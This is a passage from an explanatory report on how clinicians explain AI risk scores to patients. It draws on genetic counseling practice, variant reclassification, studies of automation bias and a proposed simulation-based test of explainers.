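Once people understand a result, they may ask what they should do. Genetic counselors have traditionally followed the ideal of not steering them, called nondirectiveness. It protects people from a professional's prejudices, and it matters most for choices that expertise in genetics cannot settle, such as whether to end a pregnancy.

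One criticism is that nobody can be truly nondirective. Counselors decide which options to mention and how long to spend on each, and patients notice a frown or a pause. Even a list of options can sound like advice, as with the Dutch letters that listed preventive surgery after an uninterpretable result. The profession also sometimes openly favors an outcome. *Informing relatives about their hereditary or familial cancer risk* explains that, under Dutch and international guidelines, counselors should encourage patients to inform relatives at risk while respecting a patient's wish not to.

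Another criticism is that nondirectiveness can leave people alone with a decision they came for help with. A frightened patient who asks "What would you do?" and hears "Only you can decide" gets no help from the answer. Some evidence suggests that counselors are better at informing than at helping. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients* (Jacobs, Patch and Michie, 2018) describes a study of recorded sessions in which counselors conveyed the essential facts well but were less successful at drawing out concerns and involving the patient.

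*Shared decision making* addresses both criticisms. The professional contributes knowledge of the options and their likely results, the patient contributes knowledge of their own life and aims, and they work out together which option fits. The professional may recommend something, but should do so openly and give reasons the patient can question. This deals fairly well with the complaint about abandonment but less well with the one about influence, since a patient in awe of the doctor may agree with anything. Asking what matters to the patient before recommending anything helps, because it is harder to state your own aims once an expert has told you what to do.

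An explainer should usually recommend an option when it is clearly better for almost anyone with the person's aims. The flagged woman should have the second test, and the nurse would not help her by presenting it as a matter of preference. A recommendation is also appropriate when the person asks for one or makes a choice that conflicts with what they have said they want. If the transplant patient says he wants to live as long as possible and then refuses to discuss dialysis, his doctor should point out the conflict.

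When the options differ mainly in what they demand of the person, the explainer should be slower to recommend one. The choice between dialysis and palliative care, for example, depends on how the patient wants to spend the time he has left. The doctor can still help by describing an ordinary week under each option, and can give an opinion if the patient asks: "You've told me that being at home matters most to you, so I would look at home dialysis first. If the travel doesn't bother you, I'd say something different." The patient can then correct the doctor if something else matters more to him.

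Explainers shouldn't recommend an option if they don't know the options well enough or don't work for the person affected. For example, a caseworker who explains a risk score to parents also reports on them, so the parents need advice from a lawyer.

### When the explainer disagrees with the model

Recommending is harder when the explainer and the model disagree. Explainers naturally trust their own judgment, but this can lead to worse recommendations if the model is usually better. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study from *Science* that tested MAI-DxO, the company's diagnostic system, which uses AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. The system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

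| Simulated cases | System correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Suppose the system and a physician both diagnose 100 of the very hard cases. The system gets 83 right and the physician 36. Because the system is wrong in only 17 cases, the physician alone can be right in at most 17. Even then, the system alone would be right in 64. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system at least 79% of the time (64 of 81), however their mistakes overlap. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives at least 73%. A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis would get 47 fewer diagnoses right than the system in every 100 hard cases.

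The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study is planned. The figures also don't apply to other tools. In the simulation, the system could request any information it needed, but a risk score based on existing records can't account for something missing from them, such as a patient having stopped a drug two weeks ago.

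That difference suggests that a specific fact the model doesn't have is a good reason to override it. A feeling that the score is wrong is a good reason to look again, but if a second look reveals nothing, the explainer should hesitate to overrule a model with a better record. An explainer who isn't responsible for the decision, such as a nurse, should take the disagreement to the clinician who is, preferably before talking to the patient.

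The patient should hear about a disagreement that could affect the decision, together with the reason for it and what would settle it. If the transplant patient's score were low, his doctor might say:

"The software puts your risk at 5%. I think it's higher, because last week's biopsy shows new scarring and the software doesn't have that result yet. I'd like to repeat your blood tests now instead of waiting three months."

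If the doctor has no such reason, honesty sounds different:

"The software rates your risk higher than I would. I've looked again and can't find anything it has missed, and it has a good record with patients like you. I suggest we do the extra test."

The explainer should also write the disagreement down. The record should include the score, the model version, the explainer's own judgment and whether they formed it before seeing the score, the reason for overriding the score, and what the patient was told. Someone should later add what happened to the patient, so the clinic can learn whether to trust the explainer's judgment or the model's score.

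For example, suppose clinicians at the general clinic overrule 50 flags in a year and send those patients home. Of the people flagged there, 16% have the condition, so if the clinicians chose at random, about 8 of the 50 would have it. If later tests find it in only 2, the clinicians were good at spotting false alarms. If tests find it in 20, they overruled correct flags more often than they would have by chance, and the clinic should require a second opinion before anyone overrules a flag.

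### Following up with the person

Understanding fades, so checking it once isn't enough. Jacobs and colleagues describe one study in which patients accurately recalled 53% of what counselors had told them, and another in which patients had lost the knowledge they gained from counseling after six months. A patient who understood a score in March may have only a vague memory of it when deciding about surgery in October. A short call soon after the first conversation can reveal questions that came up at home, and the explainer should repeat the teach-back before any irreversible step.

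The result may also change. *Clinical Decision-Making in Patients with Variant of Uncertain Significance* (2017) reports on 97 patients at the Mayo Clinic who had a VUS in one of the main breast cancer genes. Of these, 21 (22%) later had their variant reclassified, 95% of them to benign. Among patients who had never had cancer, 39% had both breasts removed as a precaution. Those who had the surgery tended to have a stronger family history, so it may have made sense anyway, but it can't be reversed if the variant turns out to be harmless.

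Other studies give different rates, partly because they count different things. *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing* used one commercial laboratory's records of 1.45 million people and found that the laboratory had reclassified 7.7% of distinct uncertain variants, 91% of them downward. ADLM's *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls* gives nearly 25% for the same study, probably because it counts every reported result, which gives more weight to common variants, and these are easier to resolve. In *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care*, the typical wait for a reclassification was about three and a half years, but it ranged from 63 days to 20 years, and 51 variants changed classification more than once.

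When an uncertain variant is reclassified, the news is usually good, but bad news is more urgent. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management* (Kwong, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 459 patients in Hong Kong. The variant turned out to be likely benign for 69 of them and harmful or probably harmful for 31, who were offered closer monitoring along with their relatives. Another 46 patients had a variant that went from "likely benign" back to "uncertain", so even a reassuring result may not be final.

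### Who has to make contact when a result changes

Patients can benefit from a reclassification only once they hear about it. Usually the laboratory has to tell the doctor, who then has to find the patient. Kwong and colleagues urge clinics to issue new reports and keep contact details up to date even after patients have left their care. But in the whisper-game study, 44 of 89 former patients could not be contacted, mainly because they had died, were too ill or had moved.

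Notifying patients on a large scale is possible, though. The American laboratory Ambry Genetics says that more than 4,200 patients have received notices since it downgraded 521 variants in one breast cancer gene. But *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification*, by Makhnoon, Shete and colleagues, mentions anecdotal reports of delays. The consequences can be serious. The DNA Exchange, a genetic counseling blog, describes a lawsuit brought by a mother whose child died. The case involved both the interpretation of a variant and poor communication with the family.

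AI models change too, so a clinic could use much of this approach. The main question is whether the new information would change the advice.

| What happens to the model | Whom to contact | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| An update raises a score above the threshold for action | Everyone affected, by phone | The new version rates your risk higher, although your health may not have changed. We recommend another test. |
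| An update lowers a score below the threshold | Everyone affected, by letter, but by phone if treatment is planned or under way | The new version rates your risk lower. Please talk to us before you stop or start anything. |
| An update changes a score but not the advice | Nobody until the next visit | The number is different because the model changed. |
| The clinic withdraws the model | People who still have a decision to make | We no longer use that score. This is what our advice is based on now. |
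| The model was faulty | Everyone whose decision may have relied on it | This is what went wrong, what your score should have been, and what we can still do. |

The duty to tell people about a fault is stronger than the duty to tell them about an update. "Uncertain" was the right answer for a VUS when the laboratory gave it, even if later research resolved it, but a score from swapped formulas, like those in the Dutch probation service's OxRec tool, was wrong from the start. People with falsely low scores especially need to be told, because they have no reason to come back and ask. If the tool contributed to a court's decision, the defendant and the defense lawyer need to know in time to ask for a review, and people still in custody should be told first.

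Finding the patients affected by a model update should be easier than in genetics, where reclassifying a variant can take years of research. Software can recalculate thousands of scores quickly, but only if the clinic has kept the inputs, the original scores and the version of the model. Contacting patients takes longer. If an update moves 150 of 10,000 patients above the threshold and each call takes 25 minutes, the calls will take more than 60 hours. Before switching to a new version, a clinic should run it on old records and arrange staff time for the calls.

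In the first conversation, the explainer can say that the score may change if the model does, and ask how the patient would like to hear about it. Some patients won't want to be told. The explainer should record that and ask whether they would still want to know about a serious error.

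## Training and testing explainers

Explainers have to learn how to explain a score, check that the listener has understood it, and call back when the model changes. Genetic counselors train for about two years. Few doctors have had any formal training in AI, and even those who have taken a 20-hour course still follow some incorrect AI outputs.

### How genetic counselors train

To take the American certification exam, genetic counselors need a master's degree from a program accredited by the Accreditation Council for Genetic Counseling (ACGC). ACGC's *Standards of Accreditation for Graduate Programs in Genetic Counseling* (2026), which existing programs must meet by August 2027, require at least 21 months or two academic years of training. Students study genetics and risk assessment, as well as interviewing, family dynamics, grief and crisis intervention.

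Each genetic counseling student must take part in at least 50 supervised cases, at least 40 of them with real patients. The cases must cover at least three specialties, such as prenatal and cancer counseling, and more than one way of meeting patients, such as in person and by telephone. A certified counselor directly supervises beginners at all times. Once students have mastered a skill, their supervisors focus on the skills they still lack. Programs may not let students see patients alone before they are competent, or use them to cover staff shortages.

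Students also practice with *simulated patients*, who are actors or other lay people trained to play a patient consistently. At the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC), pairs of students counsel simulated patients remotely in their second semester and begin supervised work in clinics that summer. Under ACGC's standards, role play between students does not count as a session with a simulated patient. The same rule would be sensible for AI explainers, because a fellow student who knows what a positive predictive value is may follow an explanation that would confuse a patient.

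Some of the skills genetic counselors learn are very close to those an AI explainer needs. ACGC's *Practice-Based Competencies for Genetic Counselors* (2023) include calculating risk with statistical models and explaining probabilities to suit the client's numeracy and view of the risk.

The certification exam for genetic counselors tests knowledge more than the ability to talk with patients. It has 200 multiple-choice questions to be answered in four hours, according to *Certification Process, Exam and Fees* from the American Board of Genetic Counseling (ABGC). ABGC's *About the CGC Credential* gives a pass rate of 77.2% for 2024. A candidate can pick the best of four replies to a frightened patient without being able to say it well, so supervisors who watch students with patients check their explaining more directly.

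Certification lasts five years, and counselors can renew it through continuing education or by retaking the exam. Since 2026, the continuing education has included 25 learning scenarios over five years, according to ABGC's *Continuing Competence Scenarios*. The scenarios have no right or wrong answers, so they don't test whether a counselor still explains well.

A nurse who explains one risk score a few times a week doesn't need a master's degree. The gradual move from watching to working alone is probably the part of counselor training most worth copying. A clinic could have the nurse sit in on a few conversations, hold several with an experienced colleague in the room, and then explain scores alone. Before starting, the nurse would need the completed preparation checklist for that model and some practice with teach-back.

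### What training changes

Short courses can greatly improve what professionals know and do. The gynecologists who learned to use natural frequencies became much better at interpreting a positive mammogram, and the medical residents used teach-back far more often after training. But neither result shows what patients understood.

Research on training people to discuss genetic tests has a similar gap. *A systematic review of communication interventions to help healthcare professionals* covers training for conversations about breast cancer genes. In one study it reviewed, simulated patients tended to rate trained professionals higher on communication, offering options and listening. But participants overall asked only around 20% of the possible questions about personal and family history. A patient could be satisfied with the conversation and still leave with the wrong risk estimate because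 nobody had asked about an aunt with ovarian cancer.

Another study in the review enrolled 136 third-year medical students, who met a simulated patient once before a genetic test and once to deliver the result. The comparison group had only a lecture. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, and the students rated their own skills. The residents who greatly overestimated their use of teach-back showed that self-ratings are a poor substitute for observation.

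Other studies have also measured the trainees:

- Amsalem, Gothelf and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Day Simulation-Based Training Improves Communication and Psychiatric Skills of Medical Students*, used a coding scale to score how 42 students communicated.
- Xu, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Role-playing is an effective instructional strategy for genetic counseling training*, gave Chinese medical students questionnaires about a course based on role play and tested students before and after training.
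- *Boosted Genomic Literacy in Nursing Students via Standardized-Patient Clinical Simulation* reports that nursing students felt more confident and skilled after simulated genetic counseling, but leaves open whether the gains last or carry over to real clinics.

The nursing students particularly valued taking turns as patient and observer. Training for people who explain AI outputs could easily do the same. A doctor who plays the patient and hears an unfamiliar score without seeing it written down may notice how hard it is to remember three numbers at once.

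Simulated patients are useful for recording what professionals say, because every professional gets the same case. *‘We don’t know for sure’* used them to study how counselors discuss uncertainty before a test of many genes. Two actors aged about 60 followed the counselor's lead, but each also made two statements showing uncertainty and asked two set questions. One question was what to do if the test found "something unknown". The actors had two training sessions of two hours each and tried out the script in four practice consultations.

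Researchers could study AI explainers in the same way. An actor could ask 30 doctors whether a red line means he will lose his kidney, and researchers could count from the recordings how many said no, how many gave a number and how many changed the subject. They could not tell from the recordings what a patient would have understood. The actor's satisfaction is no evidence that the explanation was clear, because he has rehearsed the case and already knows what the score means.

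### AI training and wrong advice

An AI explainer also has to notice when the output is wrong, and training has clear limits in teaching this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

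The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to error-free advice and the other half to advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which advice each doctor had received then graded the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

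| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three, the loss on those was about twice the average, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning.

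The trial shows that automation bias remained after training, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor took the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 doctors had AI training. The Pakistan trial also had no group that worked without the chatbot, so it doesn't show that partly wrong advice was worse than no advice.

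To measure the effect of training, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either error-free or partly wrong advice. If errors lowered untrained doctors' scores by 20 points and trained doctors' scores by 14, the training would have prevented 6 points of the loss. The researchers would also need to check how trained and untrained doctors did with error-free advice, since a course that taught doctors to distrust all advice would protect them from errors but make them reject good advice.

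Even very experienced professionals can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell by about 37 points, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

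NSGC's *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling Issue 9* summarizes a response by Zwaan and colleagues to the Pakistan trial. They want doctors to adjust their trust in AI to the task rather than simply become more skeptical. How much to trust the AI would depend on how accurate it is compared with humans and on whether the two make different mistakes. This is a fair point, particularly now that some systems outperform general physicians on difficult cases.

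Telling doctors which answers to doubt may work better than general caution. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each answer, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

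The doctors saw both kinds of information together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error, and models can miss the same errors. Still, a warning about a particular answer gives an explainer a reason to check it before talking to the patient. A clinic could combine such warnings with training instead of relying on 20 hours of classes alone to keep people alert.

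### What clinicians say they lack

The survey of physicians reported in the NSGC newsletter found that in 2024 only 17.7% of 1,049 physicians in 50 countries and territories had formal training in AI. Those with training were more than three times as likely to use AI. That doesn't show that they used it well, and doctors who were already keen on AI may have been more likely to take a course.

For *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Canadian residents about an imagined tool that predicts how long a seriously ill patient will live. The residents generally didn't know how AI works and often assumed all AI was like ChatGPT. They felt uncomfortable at the thought of justifying it to patients. One wanted practice on cases, "sort of like a simulation", and someone to ask once people had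 started using the tools.

Some of the residents also expected more certainty than a real model could provide. One imagined the doctor, the patient and the family all accepting that "this is the week it's going to happen". The interviewers had asked about an accurate tool, which may have encouraged this expectation. But a doctor who treated a real model's estimate as equally certain could lead a family to plan around a date that the model can't provide. A course for explainers should therefore teach both how the software works and how a prediction for a group differs from a fact about one person.

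Explainers also need time to check what they pass on. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, which NSGC summarizes in another newsletter, 20 clinicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to correct the errors, some of which were potentially harmful omissions, and they sent 35% to 45% of the replies without edits. Teaching people that AI makes mistakes won't help much if their workload encourages them to send replies without checking them.

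### What genetic counselors learn about AI

The genetic counseling profession has set duties for members who use AI but does not yet explicitly require training programs to teach those duties. In a position statement, NSGC (2026) holds counselors responsible for disclosing their use of AI, verifying the accuracy of its information and ensuring that care decisions are appropriate. ACGC's 2026 standards require programs to teach "computerized tools", but AI does not appear in their list of content or in the 2023 competencies. Programs are free to add it. The next full revision of the standards will start in 2031, and past revisions have taken about two years, so a formal requirement may not come until around 2033 unless ACGC acts earlier.

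In *AI-scending the scope*, Feuer, Holmes and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 program leaders and found mixed views about adding AI to the curriculum. Five leaders interviewed in a second phase wanted resources, training and guidelines. The researchers suggest a list of AI-specific competencies to give programs a common starting point. With so few participants, the study can't show how common these views are.

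The leaders in the first survey thought AI would have the least effect on interpersonal and counseling skills. They may be right that software won't replace those skills soon. But explaining an AI output is a counseling task, so it would make sense to teach it in the same classes as explaining an uncertain genetic test result.

Practicing counselors can already find material on AI. NSGC's newsletters summarize new research, and one advertises a two-day online program on AI in precision medicine that counts for six continuing education credits. The program covers techniques, trends and applications, which is useful background but different from rehearsing a conversation with a patient.

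Medical educators have proposed exercises that come closer to an explainer's work. In "commit-then-compare" exercises, which the NSGC newsletter describes, trainees choose an answer before they see the AI's. A method called SEED guides a teacher and a trainee through a case in which the trainee and the AI disagree. For explainers, such an exercise could end with the trainee explaining the disagreement to a lay person. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

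### A test for AI explainers

Most of these studies tested doctors' diagnoses or trainees' behavior, so a clinic that wants to know whether its explainers help people understand AI outputs correctly would have to create its own test. Simulated sessions are a practical way to test this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study that used them to test an AI assistant for doctors and found signs of overreliance.

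The listeners should be lay volunteers instead of actors, because the test has to measure what they learn from the explainer. Each volunteer would get a short description of a patient and a decision to make, then hear one explanation. The explainer would get the patient's record, the model's output and the usual page of facts about the model, but would not be told whether the output was correct. The table uses invented figures to show three versions for a patient like the one at the transplant clinic.

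| Output | What the explainer receives | What the listener should understand | What the listener should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A score of 30%, based on a complete record | About 30 of every 100 patients with this score lose the kidney within a year | Start planning for dialysis while treatment continues |
| Wrong | A score of 5%, calculated before a biopsy showed new scarring | The score leaves out something important and is probably too low | Accept more tests and not take comfort from the score |
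| Uninformative | A score of 12% for a patient unlike anyone in the model's data | The score is neither good news nor bad news | Go by the blood tests and the biopsy |

Designers have to build the flaw into the case, because one patient's outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. A patient with a true risk of 5% may still lose the kidney. Some wrong outputs should contain a clue that a careful explainer could find, like the missing biopsy, and others should contain none, as with the swapped formulas at the Dutch probation service. In those cases the explainer could still tell the listener how often the model is wrong, and the test would show whether that made any difference.

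After the session, an interviewer who doesn't know which version the volunteer heard would ask four questions:

1. What does the score mean, in your own words?
2. What could make it wrong?
3. What do you yourself think will happen to the kidney?
4. What will you do now?

The first two questions measure understanding. The third can reveal that a person believes something different from what they have just repeated, as in the Dutch studies of genetic counseling. The fourth measures reliance, which a question about trust would not measure. Volunteers in a comparison group should get the same output with only a written explanation. If they do just as well, the test has detected no benefit from the explainer.

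The clinic should report reliance separately for correct and wrong outputs. Here are invented results for two explainers.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners who followed a correct output | 90% | 80% |
| Listeners who followed a wrong output | 80% | 30% |
| Difference | 10 points | 50 points |

B's listeners are much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. But if the model is right 90% of the time, A's listeners respond correctly more often, in 83% of cases (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%) compared with 79% for B's (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%). If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, B does better only when the model is right less than about 83% of the time. If following a wrong output could lead to needless surgery, while rejecting a correct one means only a repeat blood test, B is the better explainer even with a very accurate model. The clinic therefore has to decide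 how serious each mistake is before it sets a pass mark.

Tests should include a separate score for whether listeners understand uninformative outputs. One listener may mistake such an output for a sign of low risk and another for a sign of high risk, and averaging their answers could make them look well informed.

If a third of the outputs in a test are wrong, explainers will soon start to doubt everything, which they wouldn't do in a clinic where errors are rare. Adding correct outputs makes the test more realistic but also longer. Thirty sessions of 25 minutes would already take one explainer more than 12 hours, and the result would still be imprecise. If ten of those sessions used a wrong output and 8 of the 10 listeners questioned it, the explainer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

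The test would therefore work better for judging a course than for licensing individuals. A hospital could randomly assign 40 explainers to take the course now or in six months, give each of them six sessions before the second group starts the course, and compare the two groups' listeners. The same design could test a shorter course or a script like the one the nurses in Türkiye used. A few sessions could still reveal a serious fault in an individual explainer, such as calling every low score "all clear".

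If a group of explainers passed, the hospital would know that lay people who heard them understood this model's outputs and relied more on the outputs that were right. Passing would not show whether the model was accurate, because the test's designers chose which outputs would be wrong. The hospital would also learn little about how well the explainers would do with a different model or decision. Someone who explains kidney scores well may know too little about criminal law to explain a reoffending score to a defendant.

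Real conversations are also harder than simulated ones, where the volunteers aren't ill and the explainers have enough time and know that someone is watching. The clinic could therefore call a sample of real patients a week after their appointments and ask them the same four questions. These calls can measure understanding, but they can't measure calibrated trust until the clinic learns which scores were misleading. If many patients believe something false, the cause may be that appointments last only six minutes, so the clinic should listen to a few real conversations, with the patients' permission, before it retrains anyone.
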